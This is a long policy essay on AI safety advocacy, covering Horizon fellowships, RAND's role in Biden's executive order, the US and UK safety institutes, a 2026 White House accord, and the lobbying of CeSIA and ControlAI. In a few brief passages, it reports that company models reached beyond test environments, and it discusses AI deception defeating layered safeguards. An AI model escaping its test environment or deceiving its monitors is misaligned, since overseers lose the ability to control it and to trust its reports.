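The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traces Horizon's funding. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to start, and Good Ventures, another foundation run by Moskovitz and his wife, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, as well as others in the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments. Many fellows later got permanent government jobs.

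The fellows' influence is harder to determine. One supported export controls on advanced chips while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a fellow in his office when he introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying the best chips. His office did not reply when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

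### The accusation of 2023

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry into AI regulation, and each of the three senators helping him lead it had one of these fellows. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, wrote that critics feared a network with ties to AI companies was steering Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict those companies now. That month Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that several well-funded AI policy groups had recently appeared in Washington,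 most of them linked to effective altruism.

Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for their views, and leaves fellows' work to their host offices. Someone close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that some fellows doubted the case for export controls, and some had published essays against heavy AI regulation. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still saw a conflict of interest in fellows working on policies that mattered to their funder.

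Horizon's reply answers the charge that someone gave the fellows instructions, but it does less to answer the charge that a donor can shift an office's attention simply by paying for a specialist in one subject. Still, the offices had chosen to take these fellows, and other interests had far more to spend. Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's figures. The method wasn't new either. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how a philanthropy belonging to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office.

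An earlier case shows why it is worth checking who paid. Jason Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. He then worked in the Biden White House and brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET, who became a main architect of the limits on chip exports to China. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) cites government records showing that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary but that the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers bore the cost.

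The newspaper also pointed out that Moskovitz had been a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, and that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

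### RAND and the executive order

Matheny left the White House in 2022 and became head of RAND, a research organisation that has advised the American government since the 1940s. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $16 million for AI work. On 30 October that year Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop ways of testing AI models. It also required companies to report to the government when they trained the most powerful models and to share the results of safety tests.

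The fullest list of RAND's connections to the order comes from an opponent, Senator Ted Cruz. In a letter on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), where he was the senior Republican, Cruz cited Politico's report that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for section 4. A RAND spokesperson had described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes another statement, that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers. Days before the signing, Matheny had told a staff meeting that RAND's analyses had informed a major executive action due the following week.

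Cruz also noted that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. The official may have been describing ideas the White House had already accepted, so the match is better evidence of agreement than of the testimony's influence on the order.

Some of the letter is weaker. Much of it accuses RAND of helping the government censor social media, which has little to do with testing AI models. It also says Matheny was a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Anthropic says he left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, but he was still a trustee while RAND was advising on the order, when the conflict mattered most.

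### Was this capture?

The order changed policy by requiring companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that no publicly known model had reached at the time.

The critics in Politico's article thought the donor network was protecting large companies from regulation, while Cruz thought the order protected them by imposing regulation that would discourage newcomers. The threshold counts against Cruz's view, since the reporting duty would fall first on the richest developers, and the order's long sections on discrimination, privacy and workers count against the view in Politico. Chip controls are a more awkward case, because Anthropic wanted them while its early investor was funding CSET, though many people who worried about China's military wanted them too.

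Biden would probably have signed some executive order on AI without RAND. His administration had already published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and a guide to managing AI risks. In May 2023 it announced a public assessment of leading companies' models against both, as the law firm Crowell & Moring recorded. *White House Lays Down Marker with Executive Order on AI* (Triolo and Perera, 2023) describes the order as consolidating many earlier efforts. RAND's most likely contribution was to the reporting and testing rules in section 4, which the White House might otherwise have left vaguer.

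Donors also have trouble with this kind of question. Campos and Schiff describe a dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics think the grant sped up a dangerous race. Its defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's attention to safety.

There are some signs of capture by advocates. Matheny's and Buchanan's careers show that one network repeatedly supplied appointees, and the public could not comment on drafts of the order, although other parts of government could object. But nobody has shown that the White House kept to a policy after its own evidence went against it. The record supports a charge of unusual influence with poorly managed conflicts of interest. RAND and its funders could have avoided some of the suspicion by publishing what they sent to the White House.

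### Two safety institutes

The United States and Britain each set up an AI safety institute in late 2023, and both hired researchers whom safety advocates had known for years. The American institute, part of NIST, had a consortium of about 200 outside members, according to Nover in *Biden preaches AI safety*. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release.

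In April 2024 the American institute appointed Paul Christiano head of AI safety. He had led safety research at OpenAI, then founded a research non-profit that later incubated an organisation for evaluating companies' models. He gave up a seat on Anthropic's trust to take the job. Few people knew more about testing AI models, but his career also made him easy to criticise. The Federalist (2024), a conservative magazine, called the appointment part of a "broader infiltration" of government by effective altruists.

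Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had created earlier in 2023 with £100 million. Its chairman, Ian Hogarth, was an investor who had publicly called for slowing the race to build the most powerful AI. Its senior staff came to include Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht credits Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates for both the institute and the international summit he held at Bletchley Park that November.

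### What the change of president undid

Biden's executive order had been quicker to get than a law, but Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later told agencies to review what they had done under it. In February Vice President JD Vance opened a speech at the Paris summit by saying he had not come to talk about AI safety. Two RAND researchers had warned in an April 2024 paper, which Cruz quotes, that a new president could overturn the order, and had suggested that Congress legislate instead.

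In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center was to be AI companies' main contact in government, make voluntary testing agreements with them, and examine foreign AI systems. It would still test for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Pirate Wires found that most of Biden's senior AI officials had by then left government for universities and think tanks, and that some had joined AI companies.

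In October 2025 David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers and that the California law it had supported exempted smaller developers. The exemption is relevant because Sacks was accusing Anthropic of wanting rules that would burden its rivals. Anthropic had certainly not captured the administration Sacks worked for, which rescinded the chip rule Anthropic had asked it to keep.

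In Britain, Labour defeated the Conservatives in July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 the new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on crime and national security rather than matters such as bias. The institute kept its researchers and its job of testing advanced models.

Party politics explains the difference better than legal protection does, since neither institute was created by statute. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, while Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, so a Labour minister lost nothing by keeping an institute the Conservatives had created. Whittlestone adds in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* that a government with little interest in safety may still want AI testing because it helps to spot new technologies and foreign threats.

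The two institutes also ended up more alike than their histories suggest. Both dropped "safety" from their names, kept testing models, and relied on companies to cooperate. The US government ended companies' duty to report, which Britain had never imposed.

### Petitions and an accord

By 2026 some of the pressure for regulation came from Trump's own supporters. In May a coalition led by Humans First asked him to require safety tests for the most advanced AI models before release. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Trump's former strategist Stephen Bannon and the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer among the signatories, along with dozens of pastors and local activists. The signatories compared the tests to controls on nuclear material and aircraft. Staff of older safety groups also signed, including Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute.

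By September the White House had written a voluntary framework on AI security but had not published it. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked for its release. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the large AI companies had already read it, but most open-source developers had not. The companies could therefore ask for changes before the petitioners had seen it.

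On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups also wrote to the Senate's leaders, saying that voluntary openness would go only as far as companies allowed. They wanted binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. The signatories included Public Citizen, which Nader had founded, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, whose Michael Toscano had also signed the May letter to Trump.

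On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and stop them breaking into other systems, an internal team should check that this monitoring works, an independent auditor should check it again, and a board committee should receive all the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that it has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits.

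The advocates had wanted outside audits and got a promise of them, but nothing requires the companies to undergo the audits or publish the results. There is no good way yet to tell whether the advocates' letters helped. Three of the six companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments, so the companies and the White House had their own reasons to announce something.

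A blog post, *Incumbent Advantage*, argues that the accord asks for less than the companies had publicly demanded, and mostly describes what they already do. The accord, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, the post argues, smaller rivals would have to build compliance departments that the six signatories already have. This is a prediction about a future law, since the accord is voluntary and excludes nobody. But the companies' access had already let them sign the first version of the rules.

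### Can experts still be neutral?

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, had argued in early 2025 that the methods of 2023 would no longer work. In 2023, politicians knew that they didn't understand AI, so they welcomed experts who could explain it and listened to the policies those experts recommended. By 2025 they thought they understood it. They could also find out with one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, a contested California AI bill, and many now thought of AI safety as a Biden policy.

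Expertise therefore had to compete with ordinary political pressure, and Leicht thought the safety groups could exert little of it. Voters told pollsters they supported safety rules but ranked other issues far higher. Republicans associated the cause with Democrats, yet Democrats hardly protested when Trump turned against it. The groups' demands were also too costly to pass quietly with votes from both parties. He warned that renaming the proposals "AI security" would fool nobody unless their content changed too.

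Leicht's remedy, in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, is to separate jobs that most safety organisations combine. Some organisations would only report what scientists agree on, others would do policy research, and others would campaign as loudly as they liked. Some would openly belong to a party. They would disagree in public, so that a failure by one did not discredit the rest. Leicht admits that finding separate funders is difficult, and this is the plan's main weakness. Horizon and RAND did different jobs, but Cruz linked them by tracing their funding.

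Humans First is close to the kind of group Leicht wanted, and it has far better standing among Trump's supporters than RAND had. Four months after its letter, Trump signed an accord that made no test mandatory. Four months is a short time to judge by, but the result suggests that a partisan group can also get officials to listen without getting the policy it wants.

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, had offered a different explanation for the backlash. He calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, and favours people who share its concerns when hiring and making grants. Outsiders can't check its motives, so they look at who is gaining power and resist. The more control the community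 seeks to ensure a good outcome, the more resistance it meets, and the resistance then seems to justify seeking more control.

Ngo recommends more work that informs the public and prevents anyone, including safety advocates, from gaining too much power. He would also worry less about whether officials already fear AI and more about whether they are competent, because the risks will become easier to see. A fellowship run on this principle would choose people for their ability and judgement, and would willingly place some who disagreed with its donors. Horizon says it already does roughly this, but it has still been criticized.

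A later reviewer of Ngo's essay thought that he had underestimated American polarisation, and that AI safety would divide the parties once enough voters cared about it, however politely its advocates behaved. Cruz's letter gives some support to both Ngo and the reviewer. RAND could hardly have prevented Cruz's complaints about censorship, but its chief executive did not have to be on Anthropic's trust while RAND helped with the order.

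Whittlestone, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues that experts should keep advising governments. Even governments that dislike the phrase "AI safety" need to prepare for cyberattacks and understand what new models can do, and experts can help them without pretending to share their other aims. Experts can also draft rules that have no chance of being adopted now and keep them ready in case an accident changes politicians' minds.

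When accidents happened in the summer of 2026, the advocates had proposals ready. The White House adopted the companies' version, but both versions depend on outside experts who can tell whether a company's controls work, such as the non-profit METR, which examined several of the accidents. The Federal Trade Commission is now investigating the AI companies over the accidents, and *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the commission also plans to demand testimony from METR.

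## Private advice and public campaigning in France and Britain

Horizon's fellows worked inside government offices, but most advocates have to persuade officials from outside. Two European groups do this in nearly opposite ways. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, says about 70 per cent of its work is private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker. ControlAI briefs British parliamentarians one at a time, tells them AI could cause human extinction, and asks them to say so in public.

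### Three kinds of meeting

The co-founder who runs CeSIA came to policy from technical research and at first disliked private lobbying. He now distinguishes three ways to behave in a meeting.

An advocate using the "bazooka" approach arrives with prepared talking points and delivers them, whatever the official wanted to discuss. This makes sense for someone who may never get another meeting. It is also tolerable in a legislature, where an advocate who offends one member can still approach hundreds of others. In a ministry, perhaps three or four people matter and they all know each other, so one bad meeting can end the advocate's access to all of them.

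An advocate acting as a useful assistant asks what the official is working on that month and helps with it, perhaps with an introduction or a short note, even if the work has little to do with catastrophic risk. A typical CeSIA memo tells an official that a measure is politically safe because another official document already uses the same language.

Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to the advocate's real concern. By then the official trusts the advocate as an adviser and is inclined to listen when the advocate explains the risks. CeSIA's head adds that advisers must eventually say what they believe, or they become flatterers.

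CeSIA's help to officials resembles the legislative subsidy in Hall and Deardorff's model, in which lobbyists help allies do what the allies already want. But CeSIA starts with the official's aims and hopes to change them later, and the model gives no reason to expect those aims to change.

CeSIA concentrates on ministers' advisers because a few of them shape France's position on AI. The European Union's AI Act settled the main rules, which left the French parliament little to legislate, and the president, not parliament, appoints the prime minister. CeSIA's head would rather brief two or three advisers than try to persuade the whole parliament, though with three times the staff he would assign a third of them to legislators.

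### What CeSIA can show for it

CeSIA's clearest examples of its influence are passages in international documents. The G7's Hiroshima process, run through the OECD, sends AI companies a list of questions to answer publicly. CeSIA says it helped add questions about protecting whistleblowers and about the point at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable. It also says it contributed to the section on AI behaviour in a UNESCO draft about "red lines", things that no AI system should do. One of its main measures of success is how often official documents cite its recommendations.

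When CeSIA's head described this work online, he opened by listing major achievements in AI governance and said CeSIA had taken part in some of them. A critic who works in French AI policy replied that such credit is very hard to measure and that CeSIA seemed unlikely to have caused those outcomes. CeSIA's head then added a note saying that CeSIA had not been in the room for most of these achievements. He limited his specific claims to four things that outsiders could check, or soon would be able to: the Hiroshima amendments, the UNESCO section, a video with the French news presenter Hugo Décrypte, and a poll in which French respondents favoured red lines by nine to one.

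The critic said this settled most of the dispute. But two of those four achievements are public campaigning. The other two are texts, and outsiders can check that they exist but not whether the negotiators would have written something similar without CeSIA. Requiring a company to answer a question also does not limit what the company may do.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI calls its method the Direct Institutional Plan. Its staff draft policies to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They then try to inform everyone involved in the democratic process and ask each of them to take a public position.

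García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she and her colleagues began in September 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff. She asked them to sign a short statement. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

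Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but ControlAI kept it. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get, and after 40 or 50, signatories began introducing colleagues. One parliamentarian stopped her halfway through a briefing to ask what he was supposed to do about the problem, so she now mentions practical next steps much earlier.

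The statement is easier to sign than it first appears. A signatory can accept its claim that experts fear extinction without sharing that fear. The promise of regulation came from Labour's manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without contradicting the party. CeSIA gives an adviser the same kind of protection by pointing to wording in an existing document.

By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatures, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it, 48.5 per cent signed. That rate covers only politicians who agreed to meet, so the rest of Parliament would probably be harder to persuade.

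lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest and cheapest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and counts some of its staff as founders, as they disclose. Their figures look less impressive for the House of Commons alone. Only about half of the 93 Westminster signatories were MPs, which allows a rough comparison with three of the other campaigns:

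| Campaign | What MPs did | MPs | Months | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed its statement | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 192 | 66 | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 10–20 |

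ControlAI had the hardest subject of the four. Zero Hour began after Parliament had already declared a climate emergency, whereas few politicians had heard of superintelligence in 2024. ControlAI also recruited about as many peers as MPs. But it has not yet matched Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, in which about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008.

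### From signatures to policy

The signatures led to much activity in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026. In the first, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil and to seek an international ban. In March, 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Their colleague Alex Sobel had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

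Sobel, a Labour MP, became the campaign's champion. He had called for an international prohibition in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). On 8 September 2026 he introduced a bill that ControlAI had written. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that the bill would make developing superintelligence a crime, monitor and restrict work leading up to it, and require the government to seek a global ban. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because the government controls most of Parliament's time.

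Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, but it was exploring narrower action on risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Parliament scheduled the bill's next stage for 13 November.

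Signatories of the original statement asked for binding regulation, which could mean anything from incident reports to licences, so the 125 signatures do not show support for this bill. ControlAI began calling for a ban later, and fewer Westminster politicians signed the letter to Burnham than had signed the statement by May.

Ministers acted in November, but they took a different course. A Commons committee called for an AI safety law and a regulator able to pause dangerous training, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI would be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards he proposed: human control, open reporting of risks and incidents, independent assessment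 of companies, and benefits for the public. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

ControlAI can point to some connections. The September letter had asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and ControlAI says on its *Campaign Statement* page that it had presented a full draft bill to the prime minister's office. But Burnham gave other reasons. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he cited the AI Security Institute's view that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and described a recent cyberattack on the welfare department as "enabled using AI tools". He had also discussed the risks with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

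The institute's advice came from experts working inside government, and its influence is better documented than ControlAI's. ControlAI may have made Burnham's proposals look moderate by asking for far more, but no one has produced evidence of this from his office.

### What can go wrong in private

CeSIA's critic thought the secrecy was a bigger problem than the claims of credit. If an adviser writes a poor memo, nobody outside the ministry sees it, so nobody corrects it. With so few officials involved, one clumsy organisation could also make them distrust all the others, who would not know why. The critic wanted advocates to tell officials plainly what they believe and why, not to do less private work. An adviser could also show memos to a few outside experts, or publish them once the decision is over.

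The best evidence that advocates are tempted to flatter officials comes from CeSIA. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, CeSIA's head admits that the group removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now regrets. About ten organisations, most of which had publicly backed AI red lines, then invited CeSIA to sign a joint submission to an international consultation. The submission named no risks because its drafters feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined and sent its own submission, which named the risks.

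He also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Most of the groups that made submissions probably work on other subjects, so this is poor evidence of self-censorship. But it suggests that an official could read many submissions without learning that anyone worries about losing control of AI.

Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI similarly criticizes CeSIA for counting citations. He argues that officials cite language they already find acceptable, so a high count may show how well CeSIA has adapted to them. CeSIA's head takes this criticism seriously and thinks the disagreement is partly technical. People who work with officials tend to believe in stacking many imperfect safeguards, such as testing, audits and incident reports, while ControlAI and similar groups tend to doubt that this will hold against a very capable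 AI.

Suppose three safeguards would each miss one dangerous system in five. If they fail for unrelated reasons, all three will miss only eight dangerous systems in a thousand, but if the same skill at deception defeats all three, they will miss 200. Each paragraph CeSIA adds to an official document is worth having if the safeguards fail independently, but if they fail together, the documents may mostly provide reassurance. CeSIA's head thinks legal safeguards such as audits and liability fail for fairly separate reasons, but he is less sure about technical ones.

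Private access also depends on who holds office. France will elect a new president in spring 2027, and many of the advisers CeSIA knows will leave. Groups can lose support in a legislature too. The Conservative Environment Network once had more than 130 MPs, but only 49 after the 2024 British election. ControlAI has reduced this risk somewhat by recruiting supporters from several parties. That approach was hardly tested when Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in 2026, since Labour stayed in power and Kanishka Narayan stayed on as AI minister.

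### What can go wrong in public

The head of CeSIA mainly worries that public campaigners may use their only meeting with an important official to give a speech, and that holding out for a moratorium may lead them to ignore modest measures that could pass.

ControlAI mentions extinction in its first meeting with an MP, but its staff can still be patient and polite. García Martínez once refused an MP's offer of coffee because time was short. Her colleague accepted, and she watched with alarm as the MP joined a long queue. The colleague told her afterwards that people who rush through their talking points seem to want only a signature. She now accepts the coffee.

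The second worry is stronger. Burnham's safeguards and the committee's proposals include incident reporting and independent checks, which are close to the modest measures CeSIA's head has in mind. Ministers will need help with the details, and ControlAI has little contact with ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other industry supporters over roughly the period of ControlAI's campaign, and about one with ControlAI. Still, ControlAI has also asked for measures other than a ban. Sobel's March amendment would have created emergency powers without prohibiting any research.

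### Should advocates build a movement?

ControlAI mostly recruits politicians, while PauseAI wants ordinary people to demand a halt to the development of more powerful AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, argued in 2023 that AI safety groups had relied almost entirely on working inside institutions and had neglected pressure from outside. Her model was animal welfare, where one charity praises the meat company Tyson Foods for investing in substitutes while another campaigns against it. Companies concede more to the friendly group when they also face the hostile one.

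Elmore wants a worldwide pause on the most advanced models until companies prove that it is safe to proceed. She thinks public campaigners only need to say what they want, because legislators will write the detailed law. Polls at the time found that 58 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause, though AI ranked low among voters' priorities. Elmore's greatest fear was that one politician would adopt the slogan and everyone who disliked that politician would turn against it.

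Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, argues that a public campaign for AI safety would do more harm than good. Useful AI policies change with the technology, but a movement that has rallied people behind one demand cannot easily switch to another. For instance, a pause at the level of GPT-4 would already be unworkable. The movement could also shift its focus to larger grievances about jobs or the environment, and opponents could trace its funding and dismiss real public concern as manufactured.

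Elmore's broad demand for a pause is less likely to become outdated than the demands Leicht has in mind, but legislators could call almost anything a pause, and the same weakness hurt the nuclear freeze. Leicht would rather see narrow groups that speak for an identifiable constituency, such as Encode, which combined its base of young activists with work on laws against sexual images of children. Such groups have clearer demands, but most of these will not be about losing control of AI.

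Leicht also worries that protesters will discredit the experts. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in late 2025 over an alleged threat from a member of another group, Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. The same article describes research by Social Change Lab on Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The blockades were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then made progress. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when people can easily tell them apart, but he doubts that people could in AI safety, where radicals and moderates may share funders.

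PauseAI, like ACT UP, both protests and helps officials with their work. Westminster Brief's *AI Safety* records that an MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety thanked two of the group's members for helping to prepare it and urged colleagues to read PauseAI's briefing. The group's protests had not made this MP unwilling to thank it by name.

CeSIA's head has also moved partly towards Elmore's view. He withdrew a remark that the public has no power, noting that child safety tops the AI agenda in several countries because voters care about it. CeSIA uses its own poll to assure advisers that they can support red lines without political risk.

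### Who pays for lobbying

The Center for AI Policy tried to do in Congress roughly what ControlAI does in Westminster. It wanted the government to license advanced AI, and it also supported smaller measures such as whistleblower protection. Its staff held more than 406 meetings with congressional aides in two years. By its own account, three offices accepted changes that meaningfully strengthened draft bills. It ran out of money and closed in 2025.

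A former employee first blamed donors, estimating that less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding goes to advocacy. Many American foundations also cannot fund organisations that mainly lobby. But after talking to people who knew the donors, the employee gave more weight to the centre's own mistakes. It had hired too quickly, its leaders had disagreed about direction, and two founding members had left early.

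One closure with several causes is not enough evidence that donors refuse to fund direct lobbying. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as one of ControlAI's backers. ControlAI may have a fundraising advantage because anyone can count signatures, whereas a private memo or a changed clause in a draft bill is much harder to show to a donor. That could lead donors to fund signature-gathering even where a few good memos would do more.

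### Parliaments, presidents and treaties

In Britain, ministers sit in Parliament and need its support, so pressure from ordinary MPs can change what they do. Some of the MPs ControlAI briefs may also become ministers. Briefing MPs one by one is therefore a sensible way to start. But the government can let a bill like Sobel's run out of time, so the campaign still has to persuade ministers.

CeSIA's preference for advisers suits France, though its head overstates the president's power by comparing it to a king's. In December 2024 the National Assembly voted out the prime minister, Michel Barnier, after three months in office. On AI, EU law limits French legislators more than the president does, because it already covers much of the subject. Officials in Brussels now decide how strictly to enforce that law, and they hear mostly from companies. *The current bottleneck is political will, not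 research* cites Corporate Europe Observatory figures showing that 84 of the European Commission's 97 senior meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

In the United States, Congress can pass a law that outlasts a president, but advocates must usually persuade both chambers and the White House. In about nine months, with little more than one full-time employee, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices. Those meetings began to build awareness, but they fell far short of securing the votes to pass a bill.

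ControlAI ultimately wants an international ban, which no parliament can pass. Presidents, ministers and diplomats would have to negotiate it, helped by advisers like the ones CeSIA writes to. ControlAI's supporters in Parliament can press Burnham to raise a ban at the G20, but someone will also have to persuade the officials who draft the text.

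## Writing state AI laws with a legislator: California, New York and Utah

Bills like the one ControlAI wrote for a British MP rarely pass, but outside groups write many of the bills that become law in California. AI safety groups have written two bills there, both with the same state senator. The governor vetoed the first in 2024 and signed the second, a weaker bill, in 2025.

### What a bill's sponsor does

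In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the legislator whose name is on it. California calls that legislator the author. Micheli (2019) explains that a sponsor there is the person or group that brought the bill to the author. The amount of work this involves isn't fixed. The legislative director of an anti-tax group said, "Sponsorship means we take ownership." Steve Smith of the California Labor Federation told KQED that sponsorship meant working closely with the author and helping to run a public campaign.

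The California legislature's published analyses of each bill may list its sponsors, and the political scientist Mary Kroeger used them to count sponsored bills. She found that between 1993 and 2014, 40 per cent of the bills introduced had an outside sponsor, as did over 60 per cent of those that became law. In the 2013–14 session, according to KQED, 67 per cent of sponsored bills became law, compared with 43 per cent of all bills.

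Groups may prefer to sponsor bills that would have passed anyway. Kroeger found that sponsored bills were still more likely to pass than unsponsored bills that were otherwise similar. But a group can often tell how determined a bill's author is, which a researcher can't easily measure.

A sponsoring group drafts a bill with a legislator and provides the kind of help that Hall and Deardorff call a legislative subsidy. Micheli describes a common criticism that legislators don't fully understand the bills their sponsors give them.

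### SB 1047 and its concessions

Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco who chaired the state Senate's budget committee, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice (now Encode), and Economic Security California Action.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) summarises the main duties. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to adopt a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. It would also have had to assess the risks and hire outside auditors, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The state could have sued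 developers that broke these rules.

Anthropic (2024) told legislators in July that it would support the bill if they accepted all its amendments. Its main objection was that the state could punish a company for an inadequate safety plan before anyone had been hurt. It said nobody yet knew what a good plan looked like, and that its own had proved ambiguous the first time it was used. It wanted companies to write their own plans, and the state to penalise them mainly for failing to publish a plan, breaking it or lying about it. If a catastrophe happened, a poor plan would count against the company when a court decided whether it had taken reasonable care.

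Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, described the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund:

- The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause one.
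- The bill would no longer create a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers. An existing agency would take over its most important work, supervised by a nine-member board.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model would have no duties under the bill.

Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. Other amendments made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with some redactions, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could face penalties.

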